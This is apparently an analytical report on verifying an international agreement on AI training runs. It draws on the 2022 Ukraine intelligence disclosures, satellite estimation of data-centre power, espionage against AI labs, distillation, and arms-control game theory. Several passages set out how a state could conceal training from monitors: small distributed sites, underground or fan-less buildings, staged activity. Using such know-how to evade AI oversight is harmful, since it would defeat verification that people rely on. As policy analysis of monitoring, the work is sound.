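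Four years later, outsiders still can't say where the best intelligence came from. Two people told Taipei Times that it probably included intercepts from the Russian general staff's planning department, while the journalist Bob Woodward has written of a human source in the Kremlin. This suggests the vetting kept much from the public, but Russian investigators may have learned more. Huminski thinks Moscow will certainly have searched for the leaks, and both sides would probably keep any source it found secret.

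### Persuading the allies

Only Britain and the Baltic states accepted that a full-scale war was coming, according to a Washington Post reconstruction summarised in LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). Poland changed its mind in the last two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about Russian troops in Belarus. French military intelligence was convinced only on the evening before the attack. That evening, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, flew to Kyiv for meetings, and Polish intelligence officers had to help him leave the next day.

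The missing evidence explains some of this disbelief, but probably not most of it. The French ambassador to Ukraine said that his government had the same information about the troops but disagreed about Putin's intentions. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would fight. European analysts reasoned that this was still four million people, far too many for the force Russia had assembled, and that Putin would not start a war he was likely to lose. They judged the plan correctly, but Putin invaded anyway.

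President Volodymyr Zelensky didn't believe the raw evidence either. In the second week of February, Ukraine's own border guards intercepted a report from a Chechen commander in Belarus that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky was still unconvinced after his officials showed him the recording, according to a source who spoke to Taipei Times. Handing over an intercept may therefore do little to persuade a government that finds the conclusion irrational.

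Washington had good access to Russia's plans but made a different mistake, misjudging whether they would work. It relied heavily on Russia's own estimates of its army and expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two. In November, the Pentagon firmly refused a request for better weapons from Ukraine's defence minister, who later compared his country's position to that of a neighbour with terminal cancer. The Intercept (2022) reports that by February the CIA was planning to support an insurgency against a victorious Russia.

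The allies could still prepare for an invasion they didn't expect. Haines recalled Biden saying that the allies needed to see it as "a plausible possibility" so that joint planning could begin. Sullivan described a bargain in which the United States would take diplomacy seriously if the Europeans took planning seriously. Many European embassies in Kyiv drew up evacuation plans and cut their staff while their governments still predicted there would be no war.

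### Sanctions, pretexts and deterrence

Gustafson and colleagues credit the warnings with making the legal case for sanctions easier and strengthening the argument in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles. CISAC's *Open Secrets* calls the disclosures "very effective" in rallying allies to respond quickly, and Burns said that allied leaders had told him much the same. Officials benefit from this account, though, and Drezner cautions in *What I Learned about how the U.S. Handled the Run-Up* that their recollections always include some self-serving commentary.

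In Germany, the effect of the releases is hard to separate from the effect of the events they predicted. In December Chancellor Olaf Scholz's new government wanted a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February he was threatening serious consequences and dismissing Russian claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine as ridiculous. Dylan and Maguire think the releases contributed, because they gave legislators and journalists something to press him with. But the number of Russian troops was also growing, and Scholz refused to threaten the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline publicly or send lethal weapons until Russia recognised the breakaway regions and then invaded. Like the other favourable verdicts, this one rests on testimony and the order of events, not on an estimate of how opinion would have moved without the releases.

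The effect of the American warnings on Russia's pretexts is also uncertain because, when a predicted provocation never happens, outsiders can't tell whether the warning prevented it or the intelligence was wrong. Dylan and Maguire recall that Britain sent forces to Kuwait in 1961 to stop an Iraqi attack that never came, which made the original assessment look mistaken. Huminski says the warnings may have stopped some staged provocations, if Russia needed a pretext at all and meant it for Western audiences. Russia did circulate forged evidence against Ukraine in 2022, but independent analysts using open sources exposed it quickly and needed little help from intelligence agencies.

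The disclosures did not deter Russia from invading. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, had told Parliament on 25 January that declassifying the intelligence was meant to help achieve "credible deterrence". Huminski doubts that anything short of Ukraine's surrender would have stopped Putin. Dylan and Maguire ask whether the publicity made it harder for Putin to back down without losing face. They also suggest that by January the main aim may have shifted from deterring the invasion to discrediting Russia's excuses for it.

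An earlier private warning had seemed to work. In April 2021, during a previous Russian build-up, Biden phoned Putin and offered a summit, and Russia soon announced that its exercises were over. American officials thought they had defused the threat, but in hindsight it seems more likely that Putin had only postponed an invasion. A pause after a private warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning changed a rival's plans.

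Publicity also harmed the country it was meant to protect. Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy even if Russia never attacked, and he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". By one estimate, the economic damage exceeded $15 billion. In November he sent an official to a European capital to say that the war scare was an American pressure tactic. Ukrainians still disagree about his decision to play down the danger. Valery Zaluzhny, the army's commander at the time, says that the lack of preparation badly hurt the country, while a general in military intelligence thinks that openly raising the alarm would have led millions to flee and that Ukraine would probably have fallen.

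### What made the claims believable

Anyone could buy satellite images of the troops. Outsiders could also see things that made little sense as a bluff, such as field hospitals, bridging units and stocks of ammunition. A British official said it was quite hard to explain the movements unless Russia meant to use its forces. But Huminski notes that open sources can confirm where forces are, not reveal the Kremlin's intentions. The images therefore supported claims about the build-up more than claims about Murayev or the faked video.

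The main prediction would also be tested within weeks, because if spring had come without an invasion, everyone would have known that Washington was wrong. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* reports that when predicted dates passed without an invasion, critics ridiculed the warnings as crying wolf. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that the strategy succeeded because the forecasts came true, and they worry that officials later released claims based on low-confidence intelligence just to get ahead of Putin.

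American and British agencies had a strong reason to be careful, because in 2003 their governments had justified the invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. The British inquiry into that war found that ministers' public statements had conveyed more certainty than the assessments behind them. In 2022, British releases often included the analysts' standard phrases for probability, such as "highly likely".

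The memory of Iraq made the senders more careful and their audience more suspicious. One European foreign minister told the American secretary of state that he remembered 2003, when he had been "one of those who believed you". Russian officials brought up Iraq too. But Biden's government had much less to gain by inventing intelligence in 2022, because it was warning of a Russian invasion, whereas the 2003 intelligence supported a war that Washington and London planned to start.

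Even accurate and partly verifiable claims persuaded only some audiences. Huminski judges that the campaign was much less persuasive in China, India and the Global South, where many people dismiss open-source groups such as Bellingcat as Western propaganda.

### Publishing a suspected training run

Huminski expects Washington to release intelligence in a similar way if China prepares to invade Taiwan, where there would again be troops and ships to photograph. Making a public case about a suspected violation of the reference agreement would be much harder. The comparison in the last column is an inference from the other two cases.

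| | Iraq, 2003 | Ukraine, 2022 | Undeclared training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Very little | Troops and their supplies | A data centre, but not what it computes |
| What would settle the claim | Searches after the war | An invasion within weeks | Possibly nothing |
| What the accuser stood to gain | Support for its own war | Support against Russia | Pressure on its main competitor in AI |

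Suppose a third country that hosts chips for Chinese firms thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is carrying out a secret run. It also thinks that Washington would publish an accusation 80 per cent of the time if there were such a run. If it thinks Washington would accuse China only 5 per cent of the time when there was no run, an accusation raises its estimate to 80 per cent. If it puts the false-accusation rate at 40 per cent, because Washington benefits from the charge and nobody could later disprove it, its estimate rises only to 33 per cent.

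Beijing could say that the chips were serving customers, and later events might not disprove it. A published model could reveal the training run, but a secret programme might never publish one. If Beijing cancelled the run after the accusation, Washington would have succeeded but would still look wrong, as Britain did in Kuwait.

The risk to sources is probably greater as well. Many Russians helped prepare the invasion, so information about it could have leaked from many places, even though only a handful of people knew the whole plan. Perhaps a few dozen people would know the size and starting date of a secret training run, and publishing either could lead investigators to the source.

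Washington also had good reason to use its intelligence early, because intelligence about an invasion loses much of its value once the invasion begins. An AI agreement, by contrast, needs monitoring for as long as it lasts, and a source lost by making one accusation can't report later violations.

The allies planned without believing the forecast, and that would be easier to copy. Washington could privately ask countries that host chips and cloud services to prepare restrictions that would take effect only if something visible happened, such as the release of a model beyond what China's declared runs could produce. This wouldn't require Washington to share its intelligence or those countries to trust it. If Beijing knew about the preparations, it would also know that restrictions would follow such a discovery. That would achieve more than Burns could with Putin, who had probably already made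 up his mind.

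## Observation: AI infrastructure seen from open sources

Anyone can buy satellite images of a data centre, just as anyone could buy images of the Russian troops around Ukraine in early 2022. The most detailed public estimates of what data centres hold come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from satellite images, local permits and company documents. At the end of November 2026, it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

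Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a large share for a group with no access to secrets. But owners announced many of these sites or journalists reported them, so the figure is little evidence of how well Epoch could find a site that a government was hiding.

### Finding a data centre from above

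AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, onto the roof or along the walls. From above it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch looks for this equipment together with backup generators and an electrical substation, because the combination distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

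Local records add details that a picture can't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the size of each generator. However, permits describe plans, which can change before the site is finished.

Official counts can also differ from what satellites show. Elon Musk's company xAI put gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its data centres across the state line in Memphis. Environmental and civil rights groups that sued over the turbines in April 2026 believed there were 33, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. The data provider Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added some between the counts.

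### From fans to chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how an estimate works. Epoch first identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. It has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes. The basic formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

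The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account of Epoch's November 2026 report on Horinger, puts the result at 286 megawatts (MW) for four buildings, three of them already operating.

A building's cooling shows how much equipment it could support, but some of the racks may be empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore multiplies capacity by 76 per cent, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. This reduces the estimate from 286 MW to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch expects once all four buildings are operating. The three buildings operating by August account for 170 MW.

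Finally, Epoch divides this power by what each chip needs, including its share of the memory, networking and other equipment. The roof hides the chips, so Epoch infers their type from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out to roughly 1,500 watts for each chip and its supporting equipment. Together they can do as much computing as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the unit Epoch uses to compare sites.

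Epoch thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that gives a range of 121 to 238 MW, or 81,000 to 158,000 chips if the other assumptions are right. Mistaking the type of chip could cause a larger error. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. If a site like Horinger held smuggled Nvidia chips, the same cooling could support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s.

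The occupancy rate is another weak point because it describes a whole development zone rather than Huawei's buildings. This matters especially in China, where chips are scarcer than electricity and a finished building may not have its equipment yet.

Even so, the estimate is good enough to show that Horinger could break the reference agreement within a few months if the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs. A run using 30 per cent of the chips' rated speed would reach that threshold in about 24 days. If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, it would take 17 or 34 days instead, and training in a more precise number format would roughly double the time.

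### How the estimates compare with disclosed figures

Epoch has been able to compare some of its estimates with independent evidence.

| Site | Estimate from cooling | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha (one building) | 210.5 MW of cooling | About 212 MW, from a permit |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, June 2026 | About 850 MW of IT power | About 830 MW from a company filing; 900 MW from the power supply |
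| Huawei, Horinger (four buildings) | 286 MW | 304 MW from the substation; 230 MW from the generators |

At Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Standard conversions from the water flow in the permit give almost the same cooling capacity as the estimate based on the towers and fans. For Musk's SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Epoch used an S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 is better evidence than a social media post because false statements in it can bring legal penalties.

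In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch used satellite imagery to correct this claim. It said the site had only about 350 MW of cooling and could not run its 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, as ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reports.

In other cases where Epoch had a reference value, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model using the same reference data. The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

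The best checks on the method's accuracy come from American sites whose operators had no reason to mislead analysts using satellite images. These checks don't show how accurate the method would be if a government were trying to mislead the analysts.

### What the roof hides

In May 2026 Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI examined an image from June and found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels beside the building. The contract was the only evidence that Anthropic had taken over the site's capacity.

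Ownership is often just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. The agreement covers either country's runs wherever they take place, so uncertainty about who owns and uses the chips would be a serious problem in a third country that rents computing to both.

Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is used for training or for inference (running a finished model to answer users). TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has finished a 1 GW data centre where it will train its models. Both reports repeat Bloomberg stories that rely on unnamed sources. If DeepSeek later used its chips for training, satellite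 images would still show the same building and fans.

Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, so a small site may become more important without any visible change.

### Small, scattered and underground sites

Epoch warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity. A government could use such sites to hide a training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheating states to use highly distributed training, in which many data centres work together on one model. They give a data centre with 5,000 chips as an example of a site that might take part.

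At Horinger's 1,500 watts per chip, a site with 5,000 chips would need about 7.5 MW. Twenty-three such sites would hold as many chips as Huawei's three working buildings, and each would be far smaller than the sites Epoch can reliably find. Training across connected sites would be slower, but distributed training methods are improving.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips and their supply chain rather than hope to detect secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to its six main layers of verification. The paper's framework covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, and it says that verifiers would have to rule out large, decentralised collections of chips.

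Customs records can help track chips that cross borders, although smugglers mislabel shipments and the records don't cover Chinese-made chips used in China. Production estimates can set an upper limit on the number of those Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A secret programme that relied on Huawei's chips would have to take them from that supply, and a large diversion might cause a noticeable shortage elsewhere.

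When it launched its directory, Epoch AI said that large data centres are discoverable because their massive chillers are hard to hide. Putting one underground would hide the building, but it would still need vents or a river to carry the heat away. A data centre above ground can also defeat the method. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. For now they are ordinary commercial practice, which the concealment rules of 1972 would have exempted.

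### American and Chinese sites

Only three of the 86 sites Epoch covered in September 2026 were Chinese, even though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, an interactive account that uses Epoch's data, attributes the low Chinese count to the limits of open sources and warns against reading the data as a map of where companies are building.

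Permits explain much of the difference. Many American local governments put them online, and companies that want to raise money disclose more. A Chinese analyst can combine these permits and disclosures with satellite images, while an American studying China often has little besides the images. But for Horinger, Epoch did find a local government announcement that one building had passed a completion check around 23 September.

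China isn't hiding its largest projects. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, the energy company Envision is building a complex called Galaxy Campus. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* summarises an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit, which used satellite images to follow the site from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase about 15 months later. The images confirm the speed of construction, but the other figures, including room for a million AI chips and more than 2 GW of power, are Envision's plans.

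CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* describes reporters driving for miles between unfinished data centres in Ulanqab. They could see server racks and cooling fans from the road. As many as 30,000 workers have come from across China for the project, so it would be hard to keep secret in any case.

Chinese sites are also smaller, which makes monitoring harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, and newer figures for Colossus 2 lower this to about 5.5 per cent. A search that finds every site as large as the largest American ones could still miss much of the important AI infrastructure in China.

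### A picture that both governments can see

Open images are useful even when spy satellites take better ones, because they resemble the public signals in the earlier theory. The United States, China and any country that hosts chips can look at the same image, and each knows that the others can. Commercial images could also serve the purpose of the open satellite that NASA proposed in 1969. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence hard to verify. Commercially available images largely avoid this problem.

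But a shared picture helps only if it gives evidence about compliance. In the belief-free plan, the threat of punishment works only if a bad report is at least 29 percentage points more likely after cheating than after honest conduct. When the cheating is an undeclared run inside a known data centre, the difference with photographs is about zero because the building looks the same either way, so making the photographs common knowledge does not help.

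The agreement could make images more useful by requiring each state to declare its sites as well as its runs. An undeclared site above, say, 100 MW would then be a violation in itself, and outsiders could check for such sites.

The two governments might still interpret the picture differently. Suppose each makes its own estimate, as accurate as Epoch's, and their errors are independent. They would disagree half the time about whether a site of exactly 100 MW was over the limit. For a site of 130 MW they would disagree about 27 per cent of the time, and for one of 200 MW less than 1 per cent. In practice both would be looking at the same fans, so their errors would be correlated and they would probably disagree less often.

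Negotiators could reduce the problem by writing the method into the agreement, as SALT II did with its counting rules for missiles. A fixed formula might give the wrong answer for a particular building, but it would give both sides the same answer. Today's methods aren't ready to be written into an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methodology without detailing how to analyse the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

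Public availability also doesn't make an image common knowledge. Beijing may not know whether anyone in Washington has looked at a particular image or drawn the same conclusion from it. If both delegations went through the same images at regular meetings, each would know what the other had seen and concluded.

The images would also have to be more frequent. Epoch's timeline for Horinger has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. Many 24-day training runs could start and finish in that time, one after another, although a new building could not be completed.

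### Staged scenes and false dates

Epoch uses small visible signs to decide whether a building is operating. At Horinger these included water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and coloured fringes on the fans, which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. An operator could produce all of these signs at an empty building by parking cars outside and running electric heaters, which engineers already use to test cooling systems.

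Making a busy building look empty is much harder than making an empty one look busy, because the busy building has to release its heat. Staging therefore works better for bluffing than for hiding a run. A government might still use decoys to exhaust the other side's analysts, or to provoke a false accusation that would make later accusations less believable.

Outright forgery is riskier when several companies photograph the same place. In 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The open-source group Bellingcat compared them with commercial pictures and concluded that the ministry had given false dates. As with the Ukraine disclosures, such a correction persuades only people who trust the group making it.

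### Governments can cut off the supply

In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government system that distributes commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar, since renamed Vantor. The suspension was part of a wider pause in sharing intelligence with Kyiv. The United States restored access within days, after talks in Saudi Arabia, but it had shown that it could quickly cut off a country at war from these images.

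The US government had other ways to limit the supply of satellite images well before then. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign suppliers. In 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the American campaign there.

Under a similar restriction on images of data centres, both parties to the reference agreement could still use their own satellites. The United States has spy satellites, and China has spy satellites and a commercial fleet called Jilin-1. Third countries and independent groups would lose the most. Epoch buys detailed images from Vantor and from Airbus, a European company, so it would have an alternative if Washington restricted American suppliers. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images would still show cleared land and new buildings, but they are too coarse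 for counting fans.

The agreement could therefore bar both governments from restricting commercial images of declared sites, and name image suppliers in several countries. If a supplier stopped selling these images, its customers would notice, and a government that had ordered it to stop would have to explain why.

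## The record of espionage on AI developers

A spy in an AI laboratory or a hacker in its network could find out what a data centre's chips are computing, which satellites can't show. Reading the cluster's job schedule may be enough. The same access might let them copy a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or the methods used to build it. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

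If Chinese security officers found American spyware on a laboratory's servers, they couldn't tell whether the United States was checking compliance with the reference agreement or stealing the model. The United States might not have decided, since software that reads job schedules this month could copy the model's weights next month. China could also treat the intrusion as a crime whatever its purpose, because treaties have protected only intelligence collection from a distance.

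### Convictions, charges and allegations

The table separates court findings from allegations. The first three entries come from a New York Times investigation and other reports summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

| Accusation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linwei Ding stole Google's AI secrets for China's benefit | Jury convicted him on 29 January |
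| Abdulrahman Alfozan hid a recorder in an OpenAI conference room | Charged; pleads not guilty |
| Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed, is a Chinese intelligence asset | Allegation from three House committee chairmen; Beijing denies it |
| Chinese developers copied American models through their answers | Accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic; DeepSeek disputes OpenAI's |

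Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure. An FBI official called his conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI. Under American law, that crime requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but the government need not have ordered it, so the verdict doesn't prove that Chinese intelligence directed him. Although this is the clearest case of theft, the stolen material would also have helped a treaty monitor check compliance, because documents about infrastructure can show how a company connects and manages its chips.

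Prosecutors have not accused Alfozan, a Saudi national, of working for a foreign government. They found hundreds of audio files on his computer and say they are still investigating what he meant to do with them. In Huang's case, the chairmen described a "publicly reported" asset, and China's foreign ministry called the claim "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committee leaders that he didn't believe the woman was a spy.

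The evidence that spying is increasing is weaker. One member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy seduces a target, had nearly doubled in a year. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports an American intelligence warning that China is mobilising officials, companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and chip technology. A Pentagon agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from 2,700 in its previous report, but its figures cover defence contractors and universities, not AI firms alone. The number of prosecutions is also a poor guide. A federal strike force against technology theft had brought charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, but the Trump administration later disbanded it, so a future drop in cases might only reflect a lack of investigators.

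There is even less public evidence of state-linked hacking. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed malicious software to its employees, and that its security systems had blocked the emails. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties. A successful state operation would probably stay secret, so these reports are weak evidence of how often such operations succeed.

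The New York Times investigation named Russia, Persian Gulf states and rival companies as suspects, as well as China. According to the Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'*, American prosecutors in November charged a Russian, Igor D'iu, with targeting a technology and defence company in Palo Alto that helps Ukraine. Prosecutors say his handlers told him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop and leave his own laptop near the company's property to get into its network. Washington might mistake a similar Russian operation against an AI laboratory for a Chinese one and retaliate against Beijing.

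### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, they ask the model many questions and train their own model on the answers. The technique is common, but American companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records, and both companies gain commercially if Washington restricts their competitors. During the peer review of a 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek's researchers said that their R1 model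 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web training data would have included text written by other AI models.

Distillation doesn't help a state check the reference agreement, because a model's answers don't reveal whether its developer declared the training run. It also makes checking harder. If a Chinese developer published a model too capable to have come from China's declared runs alone, it would look like evidence of a secret run, but the developer might have distilled an American model in a run below the threshold. American companies could check their customer records for signs of distillation, but Beijing would have little reason to trust their findings.

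### American spying in China

In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, which now makes China's leading AI chips. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military and learning how to exploit the equipment Huawei sold abroad, so that the agency could spy on the company's customers. To Huawei, the search for military links would have looked the same as preparation for further spying.

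American officials replied that they don't pass stolen secrets to American companies to make them more competitive. China has never accepted this distinction, and it would offer little reassurance about AI, because a laboratory's methods can be useful to both the military and companies.

American agents in China have also proved vulnerable. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. A monitoring system that depended on such sources could fail within two years, and the government relying on it might not know why its reports had stopped.

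### Security as the price of transparency

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states don't just open their sites to prove compliance. The access that shows a base holds no banned weapons can also show how to attack it. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring side a dangerous advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both. For instance, the paper argues that Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons.

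States can avoid the problem if their own intelligence is good enough. Coe and Vaynman's model gives the condition for a deal in which the monitored state stays closed to inspectors, as it does in the reference agreement. With their notation slightly simplified, it is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that spying detects it in a round when it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined saving from keeping the deal rather than letting it collapse. G is how much better off a cheat is if it succeeds than if it gets caught, and k is the cost of trying. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that a cheat can lose, because the other state can withdraw the rewards of the deal if the programme succeeds or spying exposes it.

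The figures below are illustrative, with δ at 0.9, λ at 0.2 and k at 0.1.

| Situation | G | S | Detection needed each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme brings a large lead | 8 | 3 | 37% |
| Rival's theft shrinks that lead | 6 | 3 | 20% |
| As above, but the deal leaves both states more exposed to theft | 6 | 2 | 43% |

In the second row, theft helps the agreement. If Beijing could quickly steal any model Washington built in secret, a secret run would be worth less, and weaker monitoring would be enough to deter it. In the third row, the two states have left their laboratories less secure than they would have without the deal, so the deal saves them less. They then have less to lose if it collapses, so monitoring has to be better than it was at the start.

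Monitoring is easier in the model than it would be in practice, because the model assumes that spying never raises a false alarm and that both states see whatever it finds. The second assumption removes the problem of private monitoring, so 37 per cent is probably too low for two governments that keep their evidence secret.

Deals that rely on spying have some historical support. Coe and Vaynman note that the most successful attempt to limit arms between the world wars covered only large warships, which each power could monitor through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch without inspectors. But a warship under construction is much easier to identify than a training run.

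### How deeply AI is embedded

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that this trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses are harder to tell apart, and that access reveals more about the country's other activities when the technology is widely used. When both problems are severe, the technology is in what they call a dead zone, where arms control usually fails.

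Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors there learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. States therefore accepted intrusive inspections. Arms control became harder for satellites in the 1970s, once the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators then failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons.

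Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes covering 24 technologies, and counted 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. They themselves judged both the technologies and the outcomes. Only five episodes are in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, counted as strong support because there was no agreement, although governments may never have wanted one. The lack of agreements on drones, cyber weapons and satellites is better evidence, because states did consider limits on them.

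They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and states will use AI almost everywhere. The reference agreement avoids part of this problem by covering both civilian and military runs, so a monitor doesn't have to tell them apart. But the monitor still has to tell training from other computing, and the same cluster may hold many customers' secrets. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that political uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

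In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that better sensors make agreements easier when they work from outside a country's borders, as satellites do, because they would be watching anyway. Better sensors don't necessarily help when they need the other side's consent. The monitored state has to know what they collect, and the monitoring state may have to reveal how they work to prove what they collect. She compares a fixed camera, whose view both sides can set, with a human inspector, who can look around and remember what he sees. A hacker inside a laboratory's network is worse than the inspector in this respect, because the laboratory doesn't know what he has looked at or when he will leave.

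Vaynman expects the use of AI for monitoring to make agreements less likely. AI could find patterns in satellite images faster than analysts can, but it could also extract secrets from details that once seemed harmless, so the monitored state would no longer know what was safe to show.

Secrecy about sensors also matters. In 1979 American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites and could use this information to hide violations of SALT II. Members of Congress asked whether the United States could still verify the treaty.

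### Spying that governments overlook

Governments often tolerate spies they have detected. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models this as a game in which each country has a spy abroad and a leader at home. The spy chooses an effort x between 0 and 1, which is also the spy's gain, the host country's loss, and the chance that the host detects the spying. A leader who detects spying can expose it, which ends the game and all spying on both sides, or ignore it and get a benefit α from keeping relations normal.

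Ignoring the spy is worthwhile as long as x is no higher than

x* = α(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − α)).

With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the tacit limit is 0.11. A spy who stays within it gains 0.11 per round, or 1.11 in total, while one who spies without restraint gains 1 and is exposed immediately. The spy therefore respects the limit, and the leader tolerates the spying. If α falls to 0.4, the limit falls to 0.07 and respecting it gains the spy only 0.74 in total, so the spy abandons restraint and the arrangement breaks down.

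If the reference agreement is valuable, it gives each government more reason to keep relations normal, so each should tolerate more of the spying used to check compliance. The limit would rise from 0.11 to 0.17, for example, if the agreement raised α from 0.5 to 0.6.

Publicity has the opposite effect. In one version of the model, a leader incurs a political penalty when the public learns that the country's own spies have been active abroad. With α at 0.5, a penalty of just 0.1 per unit of detected effort lowers the limit to 0.09, and the spy no longer gains by respecting it. Public hearings on Chinese spies could therefore encourage more reckless spying by making restraint less rewarding.

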